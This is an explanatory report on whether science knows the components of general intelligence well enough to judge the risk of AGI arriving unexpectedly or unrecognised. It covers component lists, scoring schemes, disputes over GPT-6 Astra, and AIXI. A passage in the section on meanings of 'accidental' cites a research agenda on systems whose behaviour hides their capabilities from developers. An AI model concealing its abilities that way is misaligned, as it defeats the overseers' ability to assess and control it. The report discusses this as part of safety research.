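# Whether Science Knows Enough About the Components of General Intelligence to Judge the Risk of Its Accidental Emergence

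## What the question asks and the terms it needs

General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Adult humans have it, but a chess program does not, however well it plays. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with general intelligence at about human level or above, and several companies are trying to build one. Some researchers worry that AGI could also arrive by accident, before its developers had noticed or prepared. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on AI and human survival, explains the worry by pointing out that developers who misjudge what their system can do will have planned their safety work on false assumptions.

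The likelihood of such an accident depends partly on how far present systems are from general intelligence. A natural way to measure that distance is to list all the components of general intelligence and identify those that AI systems still lack. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, approaches the same problem from an engineering perspective. He observes that most machine-learning papers introduce or refine a single building block of intelligence, and he asks how many essential blocks nobody has invented yet and how long it will take to find them.

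Most discussions of risk have lacked such a list. McLean, Read and colleagues (2021), in *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, searched three databases for peer-reviewed journal articles on the subject and ended up with sixteen. Three described what the AGI would do, and the other thirteen discussed a generic system. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, complain that the lack of a concrete definition "obscures the gap" between today's AI and human-level cognition.

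The hope of listing the components of general intelligence rests on the assumption that there are a manageable number of them. *Essentials of general intelligence*, a design proposal for an AGI, explicitly assumes a limited number of distinct but closely integrated components. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that there are many definitions of general intelligence but no plausible theory of it. One survey from 2007 collected 70 definitions of intelligence. Without a theory, a list of components is an educated guess based on human intelligence. Some people who write these lists accept this, including Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind. They offer their ten faculties as a hypothesis and think it likely that some aspects of human cognition will turn out not to matter for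 machines.

### Sufficient, minimal and necessary

In this report, a component is anything someone has proposed as a part of general intelligence. A sufficient set is a set of components that together yield general intelligence. A minimal set is a sufficient set that is no longer sufficient if any one component is removed. A necessary component belongs to every sufficient set.

A simple example shows why these terms must be kept distinct. Suppose there are three components, A, B and C, and that A and B together produce general intelligence, as do A and C. Of the eight possible combinations, three are sufficient: {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, B, C}. The full trio is not minimal, because removing either B or C leaves a sufficient set. The other two are both minimal, so there is no single minimal set. Only A is in every sufficient set, so only A is necessary, but A alone is not sufficient.

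If M₁, …, Mₖ are all the minimal sets, the necessary components are their intersection, M₁ ∩ … ∩ Mₖ. A system is generally intelligent when it contains every component of at least one Mᵢ. Its distance from general intelligence is the smallest number of components it would need to add to complete one of these sets.

Two mistakes are easy to make. An analyst who knows only the set {A, B} will report that a system with A and C is incomplete because it lacks B, even though A and C are sufficient. An analyst who knows only that A is necessary will report that a system with A alone has everything on the list, even though A is not sufficient. If someone later found that two other components, D and E, suffice by themselves, A would no longer be necessary. The list of necessary components would then be empty, although every general system would still need some components.

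A claim that a component is necessary for general intelligence covers every possible route to it, including routes nobody has found, so one counterexample overturns the claim. One working system is enough to show that a set of components is sufficient. Bakshi (2026) notes in *What General Intelligence Requires* that human intelligence is the only instance available for study. Bakshi proposes keeping a candidate component only if every general intelligence would require it, and dropping what humans merely happen to have. That is the right rule, but applying it requires knowledge about minds that do not exist yet.

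Authors do not always use these words in the same way. *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (Šprogar, 2025) proposes twelve requirements as a "minimal set" and describes them as necessary but not sufficient. In this report's terms, they are a list of supposedly necessary components rather than a minimal set, since meeting all twelve would not establish that a system is an AGI. Šprogar adds that a non-intelligent system that met all twelve would refute the hypothesis. Strictly, such a system would refute a claim of sufficiency, which Šprogar does not make. Refuting necessity would require a generally intelligent system that fails a requirement.

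The toy case makes two simplifications. First, it treats components as present or absent, whereas real abilities come in degrees. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes general intelligence as "coherent sufficiency" across several domains, which means having enough ability in each, so someone has to decide how much is enough. Second, components in the toy case combine by themselves. Clune thinks combining them may be as large a scientific challenge as finding them, because a module that works well with some building blocks can fail with others. The efforts he cited in 2019 had combined around six to thirteen building blocks, but dozens or hundreds might be needed.

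### Abilities, mechanisms and what the minimum depends on

Some components are abilities, such as remembering last week's conversation, and others are mechanisms, such as a part of a network that stores information. Burnell and colleagues follow the vision scientist David Marr in distinguishing what a system can accomplish from how it does so, and they list only abilities so as to stay neutral about design. Testers can look for an ability from outside the system, but they have to know the design or inspect the system's internals to find a mechanism.

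One ability can rest on several mechanisms. A system might remember by changing its settings, by keeping a very long text in its input, or by writing notes to a file. Hendrycks and colleagues regard the long text as an inefficient workaround that fails on tasks with days or weeks of accumulated context. If they are right, a long text cannot replace lasting storage. But if engineers improve the workaround enough, the two become alternatives, like B and C in the toy case, and neither is necessary.

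Many lists mix the two kinds. Clune's table of nearly sixty building blocks includes both pieces of engineering, such as convolution (a way of wiring a network for images), and abilities, such as causal reasoning, so it makes little sense to compare its length with that of Burnell and colleagues' list of ten faculties. A machine also does not have to divide cognition the way humans do. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a magazine article of September 2026, that people with brain damage can lose language and still do mathematics or play chess. But he also quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who holds that language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning.

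Another question is where the system ends. Developers surround a model with a harness, software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the model and harness together, but concede that the intelligence attributed to the model then depends on the harness. The system as a whole may therefore have a component of general intelligence that the model lacks.

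What counts as minimal still depends on the environment. A draughts player can see nearly everything that matters on the board, so a system that faced only such tasks would have little need to remember earlier positions. In an environment where important things are out of sight, it would fail without a memory.

Computing power matters in a similar way. A machine with unlimited power could choose a chess move by working through every continuation, without any sense of which lines deserve attention. Any real machine needs some such shortcut. Clune's own example is evolution, a very simple procedure that used an "unfathomable" amount of computation to produce the human mind.

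The answer depends partly on how general intelligence is defined. Bakshi defines it as the capacity to acquire and use competencies in any domain "given sufficient time and information", so a slow system can still qualify. Hendrycks and colleagues, who define AGI by comparison with a well-educated adult, count speed as one of their ten components. Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to measure speed but leave it off their list of faculties, partly because it depends on hardware. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that definitions of AGI rest on incompatible values and assumptions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) shows that even testers who borrow an established theory of human abilities must still choose how to weight each domain, what memory conditions to set during the test and how to add up the results. These choices can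 decide whether a system qualifies.

### How a language model is trained

Most current claims about AGI concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains how developers make them. A model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The weights and a few similar numbers are the model's parameters, and a large model has many billions of them.

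In the first stage, pre-training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every fragment of a word). If it gave probability p to the word that actually came next, its error is −log p, which is near zero when p is near one and grows as p shrinks. The training program then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples.

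Training compute is the number of calculations needed to train a model. It rises with the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Pre-training a leading model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

Post-training comes next. One of its main methods is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training program rewards good ones and penalises bad ones, making answers like the rewarded ones more likely. The reward may be based on people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check of whether the answer is correct. Developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps before answering, which lets them solve harder problems but takes more computing power at the time of use. According to the *International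 AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from computing power at the time of use, and less from larger models alone.

Developers choose the network's design, data, objective and amount of compute, but they do not write abilities such as arithmetic into it. These abilities develop as training adjusts the network's parameters, and developers learn of them largely by testing.

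### Three meanings of "accidental"

People who speak of accidental emergence may mean that general intelligence arrives unintended, unexpected or unrecognised.

General intelligence arrives unintended if nobody was trying to build a general system. Evolution, which had no plan, is the one known precedent. This case has become harder to imagine among human developers. A 2017 count cited by McLean and colleagues already found 45 active AGI projects, and OpenAI now suggests that AGI has arrived or is close. A company that seeks general intelligence cannot produce it unintentionally in the ordinary sense, but it can still produce a missing component that it had not planned. *ARCHES* also considers a system for which no single team is responsible, because one group's work supplies what another's lacked.

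The arrival of general intelligence is unexpected if someone wanted it but it came earlier than they foresaw, or in a different form. The forecasting record makes early arrival plausible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters in 2021 underestimated progress on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and that the experts underestimated it by more. Clune recommends research that would produce general intelligence in an unexpected form. He proposes algorithms that search for it automatically, and expects that they would probably produce a complex machine whose workings nobody understands. Its makers would have intended to create general intelligence but would not have chosen any of its components.

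In the unrecognised case, a general system exists and nobody has noticed. *ARCHES* analyses a similar case for prepotent AI, its term for AI whose transformation of the world humanity could not stop or reverse. A system might become prepotent after its release, while its developers were paying too little attention, or it might be prepotent before release without its developers having assessed it properly. *ARCHES* concludes that avoiding this calls for a rigorous scientific theory for recognising prepotent systems, including those whose behaviour hides what they can do.

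Tests can miss abilities because testers find only what they think to look for, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) stresses. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023) makes a similar point about classification: the absence of observed new abilities does not prove that a system isn't general-purpose. Some apparent failures to recognise general intelligence, though, are disagreements about definitions. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig announced in 2023 that AGI was already here, and no experiment could settle their disagreement with someone who used a stricter definition.

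Several companies now pursue AGI openly, so the practical question is mostly about AGI that arrives unexpectedly or goes unrecognised. Foreseeing an early arrival requires knowing how the missing components arise, while recognising AGI requires a way to tell when a system has a sufficient set of components.

### From a list to a judgement

To judge the risk by looking at components, an analyst has to choose a list of them, establish which are necessary or which combinations suffice, find out which ones present systems lack, predict when and how those will arrive, and combine these findings into an estimate. Errors at each step carry over to later ones. In the toy case, an analyst who has overlooked the set {A, C} will miss the arrival of C while watching for B.

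Whether science knows enough to judge this risk depends on what kind of answer one wants. One standard is a calibrated probability. A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a 10 percent chance happen about one time in ten. She doesn't need certainty at any step, but she does need sensible weights at every step, including some weight for sets of components that would be sufficient but that nobody has thought of. She also needs a track record, which has to come from smaller events, such as the arrival of single abilities, because the first AGI can arrive only once. She might even do without a list of components and extrapolate from past rates of progress.

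The other standard requires only enough knowledge to rule emergence in or out. To rule it out for some period, an analyst needs to identify one necessary component that present systems lack and that cannot arise in that period. She does not need to know the other components. To rule it in, she needs to identify one sufficient set of components, even if it includes unnecessary ones, that a system has, or is certain to get, in working combination. This standard requires fewer facts than estimating a probability does, but the analyst must be nearly certain of them.

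*There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) argues that AGI is impossible because it requires fluent dialogue with humans, which no machine can achieve. The inference is valid, but both premises can be challenged. Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, two pioneers of AGI research, had held that dialogue is sufficient for AGI but not necessary. If they are right, a machine that never converses could still be generally intelligent. The conversational ability of present language models also makes it hard to defend the premise that no machine can achieve fluent dialogue.

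## Lists of components and how AI systems score on them

In 2002 the AI developer Peter Voss tried to work out what a generally intelligent machine would need, based on what it would have to do. He argued in *Essentials of general intelligence* that it must build up knowledge in changing surroundings, so it needs senses, a coherent way of storing what they pick up, and outputs that can adapt. He called these requirements irreducible. He added that the machine must keep its knowledge up to date, handle patterns that unfold over time, and choose which inputs to attend to, since the world offers far more detail than it could process. His essentials don't include language, logic or abstract thought, which he regarded as elaborations of the same pattern processing. He aimed first for roughly the abilities of an animal.

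Voss argued from design rather than from data, so it is hard to tell whether his list is too long or too short. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner has sensors, stores a map of the flat and changes its route when someone moves a chair. It may meet his three requirements, in which case they are far from sufficient for general intelligence. Or "coherent" and "adaptive" may mean something more demanding, but then it is hard to say how much more.

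Two later lists draw on research about people. Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from people's scores on mental tests. Three domains cover things people learn (general knowledge, literacy and mathematics), three cover memory (holding information in mind while using it, storing it for the long term, and retrieving it later), and the other four are reasoning about new problems, vision, hearing and speed. Burnell and colleagues surveyed psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science more broadly, including brain imaging and studies of patients, and arrived at eight building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) and executive functions (abilities that serve goals, such as planning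 or holding back an impulse). They then added two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, that each draw on several of these blocks.

Both lists have ten entries, but they differ considerably. Only Hendrycks and colleagues count speed, which earns a tenth of their marks and includes a test of how fast a system can move a mouse pointer. Their scheme has no domain for metacognition, and the closest item is four points out of a hundred for not making up facts. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe, earns two points as a part of reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that social skill also shows up elsewhere, for instance in common sense and in reading facial expressions. Still, a system with no idea of what others believe could lose very little on their scale while completely failing one of Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties.

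The lists also differ in how they treat knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues make it a separate domain, while Burnell and colleagues treat it as a kind of memory. Voss considered the ability to acquire knowledge the mark of general intelligence and did not count how much knowledge a system already had.

None of these lists is a minimal set. Burnell and colleagues' list cannot be one even on their own account, because a system that successfully combined all eight building blocks would already be able to solve problems. They expect a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties to fail at some tasks that most people can do, but a system could fall short of people in one respect and still learn and perform well across a wide range of tasks. They also think that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, and that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates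 to real-world performance.

### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory and factor analysis

The theory is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It comes from factor analysis, a statistical method that psychologists have applied to mental tests for over a century. The method starts from the correlations between tests. A correlation of 0 means that a person's score on one test doesn't help predict her score on the other, while a correlation of 1 means that either score determines the other exactly.

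Suppose a thousand people take four tests: vocabulary, general knowledge, rotating shapes in the mind and folding them in the mind. Vocabulary correlates with general knowledge at 0.64, and rotation correlates with folding at 0.64. Either verbal test correlates with either spatial test at only 0.32. The analyst looks for a few unmeasured quantities, called factors, that would produce this pattern. She treats each score as

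x = λF + e,

where F is the person's standing on a factor, λ (the loading) is how strongly the test depends on that factor, and e is whatever is peculiar to the test. With all scores on a common scale, two tests that share a factor correlate at the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 fit the example, since 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so she proposes a verbal factor and a spatial factor. To get the remaining correlations of 0.32, she needs the two factors themselves to correlate at 0.5, because 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. She can then repeat the procedure one level up, and explain the 0.5 by a single higher factor on which both load at about 0.71, the square root of 0.5.

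Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is also a hierarchy, but a larger one. The lowest level consists of dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction or scanning a picture. The middle level consists of broad abilities, such as reasoning and processing speed, and the top level is a general factor that psychologists call *g*. Hendrycks and colleagues derived their ten domains from the broad abilities. They describe the theory as the best supported model of human intelligence, and report that by the 2000s almost all the major individual intelligence tests followed it, explicitly or implicitly. But tests designed to fit a theory are more likely to produce results that fit it, so the newer tests support the theory less strongly than their number suggests.

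### Why a factor need not be a part

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine that is only as good as its weakest component. But factor analysis does not find the components of an engine, because it describes only how the members of a sample differ. If someone recorded the power, weight, fuel consumption and towing capacity of a thousand cars, the strongest factor would probably be size, which is not a part of a car. Every car with a petrol engine has a fuel pump, but if all the pumps worked equally well, no factor would reveal them. Similarly, factor analysis of a century of test scores could miss an ability that is necessary for general intelligence if every healthy adult has it to the same degree.

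A correlation across people can even be the opposite of the relationship within each person. Faster typists tend to make fewer mistakes because they have had more practice, but a single typist who speeds up makes more. Psychologists also still disagree about why people's scores on different tests correlate, and some of their explanations do not involve a single general ability.

The tests are also harder to interpret when applied to machines. People who can repeat a long string of digits tend to reason well, so a digit test provides some evidence of a person's reasoning ability. A few lines of code can repeat a million digits, but this is not evidence that the program can reason. Burnell and colleagues warn that a test may fail to isolate the faculty it is supposed to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues try to limit the problem by testing many narrow abilities, so that a system cannot score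 well using only a few workarounds.

Despite these objections, the theory is still useful as an inventory. Psychologists have spent decades looking for mental tasks on which people differ, and a system that fails a whole group of them clearly lacks something that people have. But the factors do not show that general intelligence consists of ten parts, or that a machine without one of them could not be generally intelligent.

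### Factors among language models

Researchers have also applied this kind of analysis to AI systems, with models in place of people. Hendrycks and colleagues report that Ilić and Gignac (2024) and Ren and colleagues (2024) found that the capabilities of various AI systems correlate highly with the computing power used in pre-training. They also mention a 2025 study by Jin and colleagues that connects the factor analysis of human cognition to the capabilities of language models. Ilić and Gignac asked in their title whether such correlations indicate artificial general intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model learned in training.

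The link with computing power makes it difficult to tell whether a general factor reflects a shared mechanism. Suppose twenty models differ only in size and in how much text they trained on, and that vocabulary and arithmetic rely on entirely separate mechanisms inside each model, both of which improve with more training. The biggest model will be the best at both and the smallest the worst, so the two scores will correlate strongly and an analyst will find a general factor that reflects only the size of the training run. Shared training data can have the same effect. If developers all collect text from the same public sources, a model trained on more of that text will have seen more word definitions and more worked sums.

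One way to separate these explanations is to check whether the general factor remains among models that had the same computing power and data but differ in design. A study's sample can also be smaller than it looks, because many published models are modified copies of a few base models. Hundreds of them may amount to only a handful of independent cases. Studies of human intelligence also have to deal with differences in schooling, but not with this kind of duplication.

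For these reasons, a general factor among models would be poor evidence that they have a single underlying ability that might suddenly become general. It would also be of little use for identifying missing components. If no model in the sample retains information after a session ends, lasting memory does not vary between them and cannot appear as a factor.

### How GPT-5 scored 57 percent

Hendrycks and colleagues used their ten domains to calculate an AGI Score from 0 to 100 percent. Each domain is worth ten points, and they define 100 percent as AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

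| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 29 of its 57 points in knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, the subjects with the most written training material. In reasoning, it got full marks for deduction, planning and theory of mind, half marks for induction, and none for adaptation, which means working out an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". It got four of the six points for recalling stored knowledge fluently, and none of the four for avoiding invented facts. It could transcribe speech but could not keep a rhythm.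 Both models got no points on the storage tests, such as recalling the ending of a story that the user had shown the system the day before.

The changes between the two models are evidence against the idea that one general ability raises every score. The total more than doubled, yet the scores for storage, retrieval and speed did not change. Ten of the thirty points gained came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero because it could not process images or sound. Developers decide whether to give a model such inputs, so much of that gain was planned. The gains in reasoning and mathematics are closer to the kind of improvement that could surprise people.

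The percentage score is approximate. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed exam, and they accept that graders may reach different totals. They also say that weighting the components equally is one choice among many. A score of 100 percent requires mastering everything tested, which most well-educated people could not do. Someone who is tone-deaf, for instance, would lose the point for musical judgement.

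What counts as having an ability is also debatable. Developers often connect a model to a search engine to make up for its unreliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", as they do the use of very long text in place of lasting memory, and argue that such workarounds can make a system look more general than it is. A grader who accepted the search engine as a form of recall would give the same product a higher score.

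In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought an AI system was unlikely to score 100 percent within a year. In August 2026, their website for the definition still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it can't be used to check how far newer models have come.

### What each way of averaging assumes

The 57 percent is an arithmetic mean: add the ten domain scores and divide by ten. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90 percent with no long-term memory storage at all, and that it would then suffer from a form of amnesia. Fares Fourati takes up this problem in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, and replaces the arithmetic mean with a whole family of averages. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores as percentages, the family is

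Mₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p).

The number p sets how far strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. At p = 1 the formula is the arithmetic mean, so ten extra points in hearing fully compensate for ten points lost in memory, even if the memory score falls to zero. As p approaches 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. Doubling one score then compensates for halving another, but nothing compensates for a zero. At p = −1 the formula is the harmonic mean, which gives weak domains still more influence. As p approaches negative infinity, the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores.

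The choice of average therefore implies a view about which components are necessary. An analyst who uses the arithmetic mean assumes that strength in one domain can make up for the lack of another, while one who uses the geometric mean assumes that at least some ability in every domain is necessary.

For GPT-5 the geometric mean is easy to work out:

(90 × 100 × 100 × 70 × 40 × 0 × 40 × 40 × 60 × 30)^(1/10) = 0.

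GPT-5 scores zero on long-term memory storage, which makes the geometric mean of its scores zero. Fourati's table gives 16 percent instead, because his calculation replaces any zero with one millionth to keep the formula from breaking down. The 16 percent is an artifact of that substitution, and using one billionth would give about 8 percent.

Fourati then averages Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1 to get a single coherence score. GPT-5 gets 24 percent and GPT-4 gets 7 percent, compared with arithmetic means of 58 and 27 percent in his data (he used an earlier total for GPT-5, which was one point higher). He argues that the lower figures are more realistic because they resemble the models' results on hard reasoning tests. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and GPT-4 scored about 6 percent on another difficult collection. This evidence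 is weak because it covers only two models and two tests, and percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable. Ten percent on a harder set of puzzles might reflect the same ability as 50 percent on an easier one.

The measure also penalizes a single gap heavily. A system with perfect scores in nine domains and zero in the tenth would have an AGI Score of 90 percent but a coherence score below 40. Whether this is too harsh depends on the missing domain. A system without lasting memory might be unable to do any job that takes longer than a day, but one without hearing would be in the position of a deaf person, and deaf people have general intelligence.

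Results under the stricter averages also depend on how finely the domains are divided. When Fourati applied the geometric mean inside each domain, GPT-5's score for hearing fell from 60 percent to nearly zero, because it had failed the parts on rhythm, music and the sounds of speech. Its reasoning score fell from 70 to 19 percent, or to 5 percent with equal weights. Nearly everyone would score zero on some part if abilities were divided finely enough, and under this rule a person with excellent hearing who cannot keep a beat would score close to zero for hearing.

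These choices matter for judging how suddenly general intelligence might arrive. If a new version of GPT-5 scored 30 percent on long-term memory storage and was otherwise unchanged, its AGI Score would rise from 57 to 60 percent, but its geometric mean would jump from 0 to 54 percent. An analyst using the AGI Score would expect gradual progress, while one using the geometric mean would worry about any unplanned improvement in memory. Choosing between them requires knowing how well other abilities can substitute for memory in a working system, which neither average measures.

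### DeepMind's test protocol

Burnell and colleagues avoid a single total. They propose instead to compare systems with people on each faculty separately, in three stages.

Testers first give the system a broad set of tasks aimed at each faculty. They keep the tasks private so that the answers cannot turn up in its training data, and have an outside party check both tasks and results. The tasks should differ in format and difficulty, since a question's wording alone can change a score. Testers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary school. Finally, they calculate the share of those people the system outperforms on each faculty, which gives an ability profile of ten percentages.

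Human scores give the numbers a meaning that the AGI Score lacks. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties as likely to do well in many real-world settings, but few people would meet that standard. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If every pair correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed bell curves, one in eleven would be. A system could therefore score below the median on several faculties and still have a profile much like an ordinary person's.

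The protocol also needs tests that were missing when Burnell and colleagues proposed it in March 2026. Their paper illustrates the method with three invented systems. They found large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and noted that many of the good tests were public, so models might have trained on the answers. To fill the gaps, they announced a public contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those four faculties and of executive functions, with entries due by 16 April and results on 1 June. These five, half of the ten faculties on the list, were the ones for which Google DeepMind thought researchers most needed better tests. In early 2026, an analyst would have had trouble finding a measurement that showed whether a leading model lacked metacognition, even though it was on the list.

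### One system, several verdicts

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that the company's examples of what the model can do included laying out a circuit board and drafting a tax return. Within days, prominent people had publicly disagreed about whether it was AGI.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He added that people might later trace AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. TechSpot noted that he had already announced this once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents. The AI critic Gary Marcus, a co-author of Hendrycks and colleagues' definition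 of AGI, objected that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition. Fortune (2026) reported that Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, since OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips.

Much of the argument concerned GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported a score of 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's own features for carrying earlier reasoning forward. Nobody in the dispute seems to have challenged those scores, but people disagreed about what else a system needs for general intelligence.

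ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra was remarkably efficient with OpenAI's features, needing fewer moves than the median player on 96 percent of the levels. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they test only a small part of the skills a human can acquire. ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reaches the opposite conclusion from the same result. It applies three criteria that the consultancy had published in August 2025: learning new skills, collaborating, and building software tools. Forrester's analysts counted the programs Astra wrote to solve the games as tools. Astra also learned during the games but lost what it had learned when the run ended, and the analysts judged that it had just crossed the threshold for learning. They called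 collaboration the weakest of the three. Publishing the criteria a year in advance protects Forrester from the charge of fitting the definition to the model. But the "competent" stage it awarded to Astra sets a low bar by the usual meaning of "general", because it requires only effective work within a specific domain, under close supervision, while Forrester's general definition requires a system to act across domains.

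Lasting memory is the clearest example of the same fact about an AI system leading to different judgments. Forrester accepted learning that disappears after a session. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, a system that keeps nothing between sessions scores zero for long-term memory storage. Its total score therefore cannot exceed 90 percent, and it is not AGI, however well it does on the other components.

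OpenAI's charter uses a different standard, defining AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A puzzle score cannot show whether a system meets this definition, because that requires evidence about many jobs. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that the definition also contains a value judgement, since what counts as economically valuable depends on factors such as wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. She concluded that Astra had not been shown to be AGI because there is no stable definition to test it against. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI a poorly defined and irrelevant marketing term.

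Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales took AGI to mean matching all human cognitive abilities. He was confident that testers could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot, which is a claim they can check. Finding such a task would count against Astra being AGI in Walsh's sense, but not under Forrester's criteria, which do not include a comparison with eight-year-olds.

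The AGI Society held that the published evidence did not yet show Astra to be AGI. According to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology publication, the society separated direct tests of Astra from results for earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which it could find no comparable tests. Astra may lack the abilities in that last group, or it may have them without anyone having measured them.

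## What mathematics proves an intelligent agent must have

Experiments cannot test every possible design for a general intelligence, so they cannot establish that a component is necessary. A mathematical proof can cover all designs if it starts from a precise definition of a capable agent, but its conclusion applies only to agents and environments that fit the definition.

### Universal intelligence and AIXI

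Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that returns an observation and a reward after each action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, how the coins land is the observation, and the money is the reward.

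Their measure of an agent's intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer program could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward π can expect in μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long gets a weight of 2^(−10), about one thousandth, and every extra bit halves the weight. Υ (upsilon) is the weighted sum of the expected rewards.

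The weights heavily favour simple environments. Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 2, 3 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.031. A specialist that earns the full reward in the simplest one and nothing elsewhere scores 0.25. An all-rounder that earns half the reward in all three scores 0.20, so the specialist counts as more intelligent. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, which favours the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their emphasis on many environments but rejects this justification. The weights also depend on the programming language. Switching to another language can lengthen a program by some fixed number of bits, and 20 extra bits would cut an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

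The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier. It starts with a prior (a set of initial probabilities) over all computable environments, using the same weights 2^(−K(μ)). It updates these probabilities after each observation, then searches every possible sequence of future actions and responses for the action with the highest expected reward.

In the coin game, suppose that the shortest program for the game with fair coins is 6 bits shorter than the shortest program for the game with two-headed coins, and ignore all other possibilities. AIXI starts by treating fair coins as 2⁶ = 64 times as likely. A pair of heads is four times as likely with two-headed coins, so after three such pairs in a row, the two explanations are equally likely. Guessing "one head" would then have a 25 percent chance of winning and guessing "two heads" a 62.5 percent chance, so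 AIXI guesses "two heads".

AIXI comes first because an agent's score is its average reward across worlds under certain weights, and AIXI maximises expected reward using those same weights as its beliefs. The best average doesn't mean the best result in every world. If pressing the left button first destroys all future reward in one world, and pressing the right button first does so in another, no agent can be safe in both.

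Still, AIXI is a small but sufficient set of components: a prior, updating, search and a perfect memory of everything that has happened. It has no component for attention because an agent that can process everything doesn't need to select. It has no components for language or social understanding because it would work them out if they brought reward.

No computer can run AIXI. Even in a single environment with four actions and three possible responses, a plan of 20 steps has 12²⁰ branches, about 4 × 10²¹. The prior is a bigger obstacle, because no program can calculate K, the length of the shortest program that describes an environment, for every environment. A computer can keep finding shorter programs, but in general it cannot confirm that it has found the shortest. Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to build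 even a practical test from the definition. Many entries on the longer lists of components may be ways of coping with limited computation, and AIXI does not show which of them a real machine needs.

### How complex a general predictor must be

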